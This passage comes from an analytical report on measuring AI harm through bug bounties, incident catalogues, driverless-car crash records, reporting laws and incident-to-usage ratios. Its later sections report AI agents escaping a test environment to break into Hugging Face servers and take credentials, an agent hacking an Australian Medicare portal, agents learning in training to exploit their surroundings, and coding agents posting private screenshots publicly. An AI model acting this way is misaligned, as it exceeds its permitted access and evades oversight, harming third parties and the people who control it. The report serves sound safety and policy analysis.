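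Somebody must also have accepted the price. HackerOne's table of payouts by industry gives an average of $488,467 for a critical flaw at cryptocurrency companies, and $2 million near the top of the range. Yet those companies paid less than $1 million in total that year for flaws of every severity, so the table probably shows what programmes offered rather than paid. An offer that attracts no valid report is at best a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw, and perhaps nobody tried to find one.

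A company could measure the price of breaking an agent more directly by offering $1,000 to anyone who gets it to send a private file to a stranger, then raising the offer each week until someone succeeds. It could repeat this with a later version to see whether the price had changed, and offer rewards for the old version at the same time to allow for better attack tools. If the old version now costs half as much to break as it first did, and the new version costs as much as the old one first did, the new version is harder to break.

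### Estimating the remaining flaws from duplicates

Duplicate reports are a nuisance to a bounty programme, but they can help estimate how many flaws remain. The overlap calculation suggested earlier for OpenClaw comes from ecology, where it is called capture-recapture. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose one hunter finds 40 flaws in a product and another finds 30, with six in common. The first hunter found 20% of the second hunter's flaws (6 of 30). If that is typical, the first hunter's 40 flaws are 20% of all the flaws in the product, so there are about 200:

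**estimated flaws = 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200**

The hunters have found 64 different flaws, which leaves about 136 undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. The hunters could easily have shared four or eight flaws by chance instead of six, and the estimated total would have been 300 or 150 instead of 200.

The calculation assumes that the code stays the same during both searches, that the hunters work independently, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. It also needs a consistent rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. If one hunter specialises in login pages and the other in file handling, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high. If some flaws are obvious and both hunters find them, the estimate will be too low.

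Hunters who use the same AI model are likely to make the second kind of error. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that if everyone hunts with the same leading models, they will share blind spots. Sprague is HackerOne's chief executive and has a business reason to emphasise the value of human hunters, but curl's experience supports part of the argument. Stenberg sees duplicate reports so detailed that he thinks people could not have written them without AI.

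The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a product has 200 flaws, but the model that both hunters use can detect only 50 of them. One hunter finds 40 of those 50 and the other finds 30. If they otherwise search independently, both will find about 24 of the same flaws. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number of flaws this model can detect. The estimate leaves out the other 150, which a different model or a patient human attacker might find.

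Bounty rules can cause the opposite error by discouraging duplicate reports. Most programmes reward only the first report of a flaw, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported it may not do so again. Repairs also reduce duplicates, because nobody can find a flaw in the current version once developers have removed it. On HackerOne, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years. If duplicates arrive only while a flaw is open, that change alone could cut their number by about half and double the estimate of how many flaws exist.

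A special contest would avoid some of these problems. The organiser would freeze one version of the software, give each team the same amount of time, keep all findings secret until the end and pay for every valid report, including duplicates. Teams would need to use a range of AI models, with some teams using no AI. Comparing the overlap in findings between teams that use the same model with the overlap between teams that use different ones would show how much sharing a model distorts the estimate.

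An ordinary project could collect some of this information too. After curl's month without reports, Stenberg expected an unusually large share of duplicates in August, because several people might have found the same flaw while they waited. Those duplicates would be useful for an estimate if the project knew which model each person had used, but reporters rarely disclose this.

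## Driverless cars, where an incident catalogue can be checked against compulsory reports

Comparing duplicates gives only a rough estimate of what a count has missed, but a much more complete record exists for driverless car crashes in California. Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone within ten days. Companies also had to report each year how many miles their test cars had driven. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, relies largely on news stories.

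*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with 75 catalogued incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. It compares those from January 2019 onwards with the collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Sean McGregor, who developed the catalogue, is a co-author. The catalogue gained between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.

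### Do the two records rise and fall together?

The correlation between the catalogue and the DMV's reports was 0.123, on a scale from −1 (the two move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Collisions therefore accounted for only about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the monthly variation in catalogue entries.

Reporting delays don't explain the mismatch. News can take time to appear, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest of the 13 correlations was 0.199, with the catalogue lagging two months behind the DMV reports. Even that was not statistically significant, because with 85 months of data a correlation has to reach about 0.21.

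Small numbers partly explain the weak correlation. The DMV had 793 reports, roughly ten a month, while the catalogue gained fewer than one incident a month. Suppose collisions average ten a month and typically vary by about five, and the catalogue records a random 8% of them. Even with no bias in the catalogue, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine which months had an entry. The observed correlation is well below 0.4, so other problems must have contributed.

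The two records cover different things. The DMV's reports concern collisions in California, while the catalogue entries come from many places and include near misses and other kinds of harm. In one entry, the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards a wildfire. Some of the disagreement between the records therefore comes from the choice of entries, not from journalists' habits.

### Agreement on the phase of risk

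Abraham and colleagues wanted to do more than compare totals. Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they describe an epidemic by its phase, such as emergence or decline. The study proposes six phases for AI incidents:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
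5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

Each phase has a different suggested response, from watching for early signs to compulsory audits. Abraham and colleagues used a formula to assign each month a phase, based on how far the count was from its average and whether the count had been rising over three months. They applied the formula separately to the catalogue and to the DMV's reports.

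The two records had the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches will occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

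The method made a low score likely. The catalogue had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. The DMV recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could never match in those 46 months. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, or 33%, compared with about 21% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is better but still poor.

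Both sets of phases are also based on counts rather than rates, so even those in the DMV data could reflect more driving. The test shows that the catalogue is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but it doesn't show whether either series tracks the risk per mile.

Someone watching only the catalogue would have had no sign that Cruise, one of the two largest sources of collisions, had stopped operating. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The catalogue's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the press was covering the story heavily, though the increase was not statistically significant.

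### Dividing by miles

Abraham and colleagues had monthly mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, companies reported 23.4 million test miles and the catalogue gained 39 incidents, an average of 1.67 per million miles.

The number of incidents was almost flat, falling by 0.007 a month. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but if the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The study takes the difference between the two trends as a sign that growing deployment, not growing risk, drives the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the data can't distinguish either trend from no change.

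A more basic problem is that the mileage figures come from annual reports that companies did not have to file for all their cars. The reports cover "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over or the self-driving system shuts off. Cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, were exempt, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Yet monthly mileage in the study peaks in August 2023. The study therefore probably missed much of the growth in driving, and the true rate per mile may have fallen faster than it found.

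California has since closed this gap. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must report collisions and miles for both testing and commercial service, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). A repeat of the comparison in a few years will have a much better denominator.

### Reading the entries instead of counting them

Abraham and colleagues conclude that formulas applied to the catalogue fail, but that people who know the industry can still draw sound conclusions from its entries. To demonstrate this, they read the entries themselves without the DMV data. They concentrated on California and excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supposed to be supervising those cars. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the risk to the public depends mainly on how far the cars drive. They looked for incidents that revealed a change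 in deployment.

Three incidents stood out. A Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016 marked the technology's arrival on California's roads. A crash in San Francisco in June 2022 that injured several people showed that Cruise had begun to compete with Waymo. The October 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian marked Cruise's exit. Abraham and colleagues say these incidents pointed to two of the most important shifts in the DMV's record.

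The match is loose, since the nearest shifts their software found in the DMV's record, in December 2021 and August 2023, came six months before the second event and two months before the third. The test was also not blind, because the same researchers had analysed the DMV data. The analysis assumes that cars do not become less safe, which rules out the change a warning system most needs to detect. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

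Their argument is still reasonable for some purposes. A reader of the Cruise entries would learn who was operating, where, and what had gone wrong, which a monthly total doesn't show. A stronger test would be to give the entries to several experts who had never seen the collision data, ask each of them when the risk changed, and compare their answers with the compulsory record.

### Deepfakes, which nobody has to report

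The study's other case, deepfakes, has no compulsory record to check against. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video that people make with AI, often to impersonate someone. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the public wants such verdicts, and that whoever issues them is responsible for getting them right.

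The researchers analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used GitHub stars on eight deepfake tools as a proxy for exposure, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for public attention. They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incident count from these measures and a trend over time, and examined how far the actual count was above or below the prediction.

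Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series shifted upwards earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. If that shift was real, the adjusted series would have given almost a year's warning of the surge.

However, Abraham and colleagues found the shift by looking back from 2025 with a model fitted to the whole period, so nobody could have run that analysis in March 2022. The date also depends on the model's settings. When they varied how quickly old stars lose weight, the main shift moved to September 2021 or February 2022. When they made the software more sensitive to small changes, the move to a high level came in January 2023, about when the raw count rose. There is robust evidence that deepfake incidents became more common, but only weak evidence of an early warning.

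The exposure measure is the weakest part. As with OpenClaw, stars reflect interest rather than use, and the measure leaves out commercial apps. From February to September 2025, the catalogue gained 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether risk had really returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

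Even the label for the current phase is uncertain. The six-phase formula classifies deepfakes since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, while a simpler version calls them endemic and unmitigated. The choice of label could affect whether a regulator intervenes. The study argues for the second because no intervention has clearly reduced the risk since then. It does credit a TikTok policy from August 2020 with a significant reduction, but the catalogue was gaining only about one deepfake incident every four months at the time, so a comparison of the three months before and after the policy is probably based on one or two incidents.

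### A crash rate with a comparison group

Crash data are much more useful when researchers know the miles driven and can compare crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes this comparison for its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 that Waymo estimates for human drivers on similar streets.

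To calculate the human rate, Waymo excluded freeways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. These choices are defensible, but Waymo made them and benefits from the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%.

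*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a similar conclusion when it compared driverless and human crashes. The researchers used crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety agency. To make these comparable with police records, they removed hundreds of redundant records, along with incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash occurred (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made driverless cars look more than four times as crash-prone as they were.

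| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes compared | Any reported injury | Serious enough for a typical police report |
| All cities | 82% fewer than humans | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

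The columns cover different periods and kinds of crash, so the two San Francisco figures could both be right despite the gap. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

A crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo, because the federal rule requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but without mileage those counts do not show which company's cars were safer. The federal agency also stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents in 2025, so raw totals from before and after the change are not comparable.

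### How far the result carries over to agents

The driverless-car test covers one catalogue, one technology and mostly one state, so it can't be used to estimate a correlation for agents. It does show that a catalogue can fail even under fairly good conditions. Car crashes happen on public streets, often with witnesses, and journalists have followed driverless cars closely. When an agent deletes a company's files, it happens in private and the company may prefer to keep quiet, so news-based catalogues probably record a smaller and less representative share of these incidents than of car crashes.

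The large number of agents may be an advantage. If they caused thousands of harmful events each month, chance would affect the catalogue's monthly total less. In the earlier example, with 1,000 collisions a month instead of ten and proportionally larger variation, a random 8% sample would follow the true number almost perfectly. But changes in press interest would still bias a larger sample, and its size could make it look more convincing.

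The usefulness of a reporting law also depends on who runs the agent. Abraham and colleagues point out that a few identifiable companies operate driverless cars under government permits, whereas anonymous users have copied deepfake tools thousands of times. An agent that a company runs as an online service resembles a robotaxi fleet, because the operator could count both tasks and failures, and a reporting law could then produce a reliable failure rate. OpenClaw is closer to a deepfake tool because people install it on their own machines, so the same law might produce almost no data on it.

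Compulsory reports also miss some incidents. Driverless cars have repeatedly stalled in traffic, sometimes in the way of emergency vehicles. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, the DMV knew about these stalls only from news reports and social media, because they weren't collisions and so didn't have to be reported. The state began requiring reports of them in 2026. News-based catalogues can similarly reveal kinds of agent failure that reporting rules don't cover, though they can't show how common those failures are.

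*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Some of these systems are complete enough for researchers to estimate what they miss. One study it cites found that US aviation authorities received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents.

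### Which agent incidents companies must report

Three laws now require some reports of AI incidents and could cover agents. The definitions below, and the European and Californian deadlines, come from Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
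| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California | 72 hours |

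SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year.

The public will see little of the detail. European companies report to national regulators, and Article 73 does not require the regulators to publish what they receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Companies may be more candid if a report won't damage their reputation. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages people from volunteering information. But outside researchers could not repeat the driverless-car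 test with only a yearly summary.

The thresholds are also much higher than the one in California's rule for cars, which required a report even for a dented bumper. The European definition covers only harm that has happened. SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement is directly relevant to agents. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition.

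With thresholds like these, a regulator may receive only a handful of reports a year, too few to show a trend. None of the three laws requires companies to report how many agents they run or how many tasks those agents perform, so regulators would have no equivalent of miles driven. The laws would also not cover most everyday accidents. The 2024 incident in which an agent left its user's computer unusable would probably not have been reportable under any of them.

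## What incident catalogues show about AI agents

The reporting laws leave out most everyday accidents, so nearly everything the public knows about harm from agents comes from voluntary lists. Several organisations keep these lists, and their totals don't all measure the same thing, though people often quote them as if they did.

### What each list collects

Editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether each submitted report describes a new incident or adds to an old one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents backed by more than 3,000 reports. By 19 September 2026, the numbering on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977. These are serial numbers, so the true totals may differ a little, but they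 imply roughly 35 to 45 new incidents a month since the 2024 count.

Many of these incidents have nothing to do with agents. Of the five on the front page at the time, two involved police officers who used a number-plate reader system to track women they knew. The other three involved a medical transcription tool that added false drug use to a patient's record, a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and a knife attacker who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan his crime.

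MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Because it collects no incidents of its own, a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. The tracker is more useful for showing which kinds of incidents make up the total. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

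The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years. That doesn't necessarily mean agents became more reliable, because the share also falls when other kinds of incidents increase faster. If a catalogue had 50 reliability failures among 100 incidents one year and 80 among 400 a few years later, their share would have fallen from 50% to 20% while their number rose by 60%.

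The OECD runs its incident monitor as an evidence base for policymakers, and AI writes the summaries and label explanations in its entries. One entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on an article about an industry report. In that report, 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. According to the monitor's explanation, the article describes no specific AI incident. So one entry can represent a survey of many breaches, and agents may not have caused any of them.

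Companies and security groups also publish lists, which are usually shorter. *AI Hacking Incidents* records attacks in which the attackers used AI, and grades the evidence for each. The agency Digital Applied counts any public AI failure that has a regulator's report, an article in a major outlet, a vendor's post-mortem or a published flaw such as a CVE, so its total can include flaws that never hurt anyone. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists only major cases. According to Claw Times, OWASP listed eight for early 2026.

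| List | What one entry stands for | Entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm, or a connected series of them | About 950 since 2024 | 35 to 45 |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | One attack operation in which attackers used AI | 177 in 2026, to 17 November | About 17 |
| Digital Applied | One public AI failure with a qualifying document | Over 50 in six months | Over 8 |
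| OWASP | One major security incident involving agents or generative AI | 8 from 1 January to 11 April 2026 | About 2 |

Adding these lists together would count some events several times. Of the 289 attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* has recorded since 2023, its compilers found 31 only through another incident database. That catalogue also measures something different from deployment risk, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a company can harm people who have never run an agent.

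### One event or thirteen thousand images

Even two lists with the same scope can give different incident counts for the same month. On 29 September 2026, the security firm Glow reported that coding agents had published companies' internal screenshots on GitHub. Its report, *PixelLeak*, describes more than 13,000 images in over 1,000 public repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations.

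A catalogue based on news stories would add one incident for September, while one that counts victims would add more than 300, making the month look unusually bad. If the second catalogue dated each leak by when the agent published the images, it would spread those 300 over several months. Two accurate lists can therefore differ widely for the same month, with one showing well over a hundred incidents and the other a handful.

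The AI Incident Database tries to handle repetition by recording "variants", which share the cause, system and kind of harm of an incident already on file. Editors need this category because, as Paeth and colleagues explain, a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely makes mistakes, and nobody could write up each case. Other events have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors can count this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when it began or ended.

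How journalists report events often determines whether a catalogue counts them separately or as one incident. A reporter may combine a dozen events into one story about a trend, leaving the catalogue's editor without the details needed to separate them. Even with a consistent counting rule, a catalogue's yearly counts would be comparable only if reporters also kept writing in the same way.

### The filters before an entry

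Before an event enters an incident catalogue, someone generally has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and tell outsiders. Someone then has to publish an account, and an editor has to notice it and decide that the event fits the catalogue's definition.

If each of the six filters lets through half of the events that reach it, only 1.6% of all events reach the list (0.5⁶). If each lets through 60%, 4.7% do. The count almost triples, although the number of events is the same and no single filter changed much.

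Agents can make the first filter hard to pass. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that in the screenshot leak, the developer had asked for before-and-after pictures, received them and moved on, and nothing appeared to have gone wrong.

Companies that do notice harm have a legal reason to keep quiet. In 2018, Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident catalogues. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, reports that this has not happened as he hoped. People who sue over a defective product have to show that it harmed them, and their lawyers would want to obtain the company's own written record of harms. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits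 pending. If lawsuits over agents become more common, companies may record less harm even as more of it occurs.

Incident counts also depend on how many reports a database's editors collect. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022 than its trend would suggest. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to limits on data collection, not a real fall in incidents. Part of the jump in 2023, when many reports about ChatGPT came in, was probably collection returning to normal, so the annual totals alone don't show that AI became safer in 2022 and suddenly dangerous in 2023.

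Any comparison that starts in 2022 is suspect for the same reason, including MIT's observation that incidents involving image, voice and video generation have increased dramatically since then. However, their rise to half of all reports is too large for a low starting point to explain alone. The historical totals are also still changing. One of the two police cases on the front page in September 2026 dates from October 2022. It raises the low 2022 total if incidents are counted by event date, but adds to the apparent surge of 2026 if they are counted by entry date.

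The last filter, the definition of an incident, can matter more than all the others. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) counts these episodes as incidents but notes that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. If the AI Incident Database accepted them all as near harms, its total would grow more than tenfold. The increase would come from companies searching their own records, and would be very weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous that month.

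### Three agent incidents and the warnings before them

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with figures on the national health insurance scheme, and gained access to both public and non-public files. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government disclosed the hack in September and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. Albanese also said that the incident may have affected other government systems (The Queenslander, *'Unacceptable': OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026). Emails and text messages later revealed delays in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). No catalogue based on public reports could have included the incident until September, about three months after it happened.

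That delay mattered because a more serious breach followed in July. While trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's August technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

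The number of CVEs was rising rapidly that summer, but this gave no particular reason to expect the incident. One flaw that the agents used to reach the internet was previously unknown, so there was no public entry to serve as a warning. They used another flaw, in a Linux machine beneath the testing environment, soon after it was disclosed. A notice about that one flaw could have helped OpenAI protect its own systems if staff had acted on it in time. Bug bounties were also a poor guide because they pay for flaws in particular products, while the main failure here was that agents pursued a test by unauthorised means.

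The useful warnings came from inside OpenAI. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Both warnings came before the harm and concerned the right hazard, which no public count did. News of the Medicare incident in June would have been a third warning, since an agent from the same company had entered someone else's system.

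In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a cluster in the summer of 2026, but publicity about the first case may have prompted the other disclosures. The Hugging Face breach also may not belong in a count of deployment risk, since the agents were under test and no customer was using them, although the victims were real. MIT classifies no more than a few per cent of incidents in any year as happening before deployment.

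The screenshot leak was different because it involved no break-in. The agents' command-line tool could not attach pictures to a proposed code change, so they put the pictures in public repositories and linked to them. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images included customer billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features. Glow's figures measure how much was exposed, but the damage depends on who saw it.

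No CVE count could have given warning of this leak, because a missing feature is not a software flaw. The agents used ordinary GitHub functions to do something their users would never have approved. Heaton adds that 93% of the cases involved repositories under an employee's personal username, where a company checking only its own GitHub account would not see them. A detailed account of one earlier leak could have shown a security team where to look, which a rising incident total could not.

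### Incidents per unit of use

Even a flawed incident count might be informative when compared with growth in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, attempts this comparison for frontier AI, seeking an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Because no single source covers either incidents or use, the report builds an index of each from public data for 2023 to 2025.

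| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits that involve generative or frontier AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) processed by AI models |
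| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

They divided each series by its own 2023 value, so that it starts at 1 where data for that year exist, and then averaged the series in each column. Business spending gets double weight because the other four usage measures mainly concern consumers. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

**incident-to-usage ratio = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196**

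The ratio had therefore fallen by about 80% from its starting value of 1. It shows only the direction of change and can't be converted into incidents per million tasks.

To check whether one unusual series had produced the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn. It fell every time, ending between 0.112 and 0.309. They then removed each possible pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. It rose sharply when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. They attributed this partly to missing data, because the company disclosures that remained have few figures for 2023.

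These checks show that the decline doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. The exception also shows how much the result relies on news reports and lawsuits. As AI becomes routine, the press may cover a smaller share of its failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI receives. If the share of incidents that become public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, that could explain the whole decline without any improvement in safety.

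OpenAI's data on its own services allow a comparison that doesn't rely on the press. Between 2024 and 2025, its content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12%. The main ratio fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's figure may understate the improvement, since a company that invests in detection will catch more violations per message. The comparison covers only one year, but it gives much weaker support for a dramatic decline than the main ratio does.

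The incident index also mixes very different kinds of events. A banned account may represent harm that Anthropic prevented. The 173 lawsuits include copyright disputes over how companies trained their models, which have little to do with how often a model fails in use. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models inflate the token count, because they can use far more tokens for slightly better answers. They also concede that three annual data points are too few to establish a statistical trend. Nor, they concede, does anyone know how often AI fails inside companies, where disclosure would damage a firm's reputation.

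The ratio is weak evidence about agents because neither index separates them from chatbots, and most of the usage data covers consumers typing questions. Agents with access to company files could have become more dangerous over those three years while chatbots improved, and the ratio would still have fallen.

### Rarer incidents and larger losses

Trout and colleagues think incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones become more severe, and they do not conclude that the risk is shrinking. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour it. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in an AI search feature, which had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026, families had filed a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies.

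A short list of striking cases is weak evidence for such a trend. Courts have not ruled on some of the claims, and the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the typical incident stays the same. If one incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million, the chance of at least one that large is 22% among 250 incidents and 63% among 1,000. Since the incident index almost quadrupled, some record losses were to be expected.

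A better argument for rising severity is that more capable systems can do more damage when they fail. Trout and colleagues cite research that found agents' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, because an agent with weaker hacking skills would probably have failed the test and stayed where it was.

A rise in the average loss per incident can offset a fall in the incident rate, but a count of incidents would reflect only the fall. If incidents per unit of use drop to a fifth of their former level but the average loss becomes six times as large, the expected loss per unit of use rises by 20% (0.2 × 6 = 1.2).

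Rare disasters make incident counts a worse measure of losses. If 999 incidents cost $10,000 each, about $10 million in total, and one cost $100 million, that one would account for more than 90% of the losses but only 0.1% of the incidents. Most catalogue entries have no reliable loss figure, so weighting them by severity would require other data, such as insurance claims.

### What one well-described incident can teach

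Defenders of incident catalogues can accept most of these criticisms, because the catalogues were not meant mainly to measure frequency. McGregor began his database so that companies would stop repeating one another's mistakes. He modelled it on aviation, where airlines learn from a single crash without waiting for enough crashes to plot a trend. A catalogue can serve this purpose even if it misses most events, as long as it includes an early example of each new kind and explains what happened.

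The incidents of 2026 support this view. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. The coding agents that published screenshots were also working around a tool that could not do what they needed. A classification by type of harm might well separate the two cases, because the first was a break-in and the second was misguided helpfulness. Someone who read both accounts could see the resemblance and test what their own agents do when a tool fails.

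That lesson came from a detailed technical investigation, however, and a typical catalogue entry contains much less information. Besides the missing activity logs, Ezell and colleagues say that information about an agent's tools is needed. They list unavailable tools among the conditions that can lead to failure, but a news story would rarely mention one. Readers would learn more from the catalogues if companies also published reports like OpenAI's for lesser incidents.

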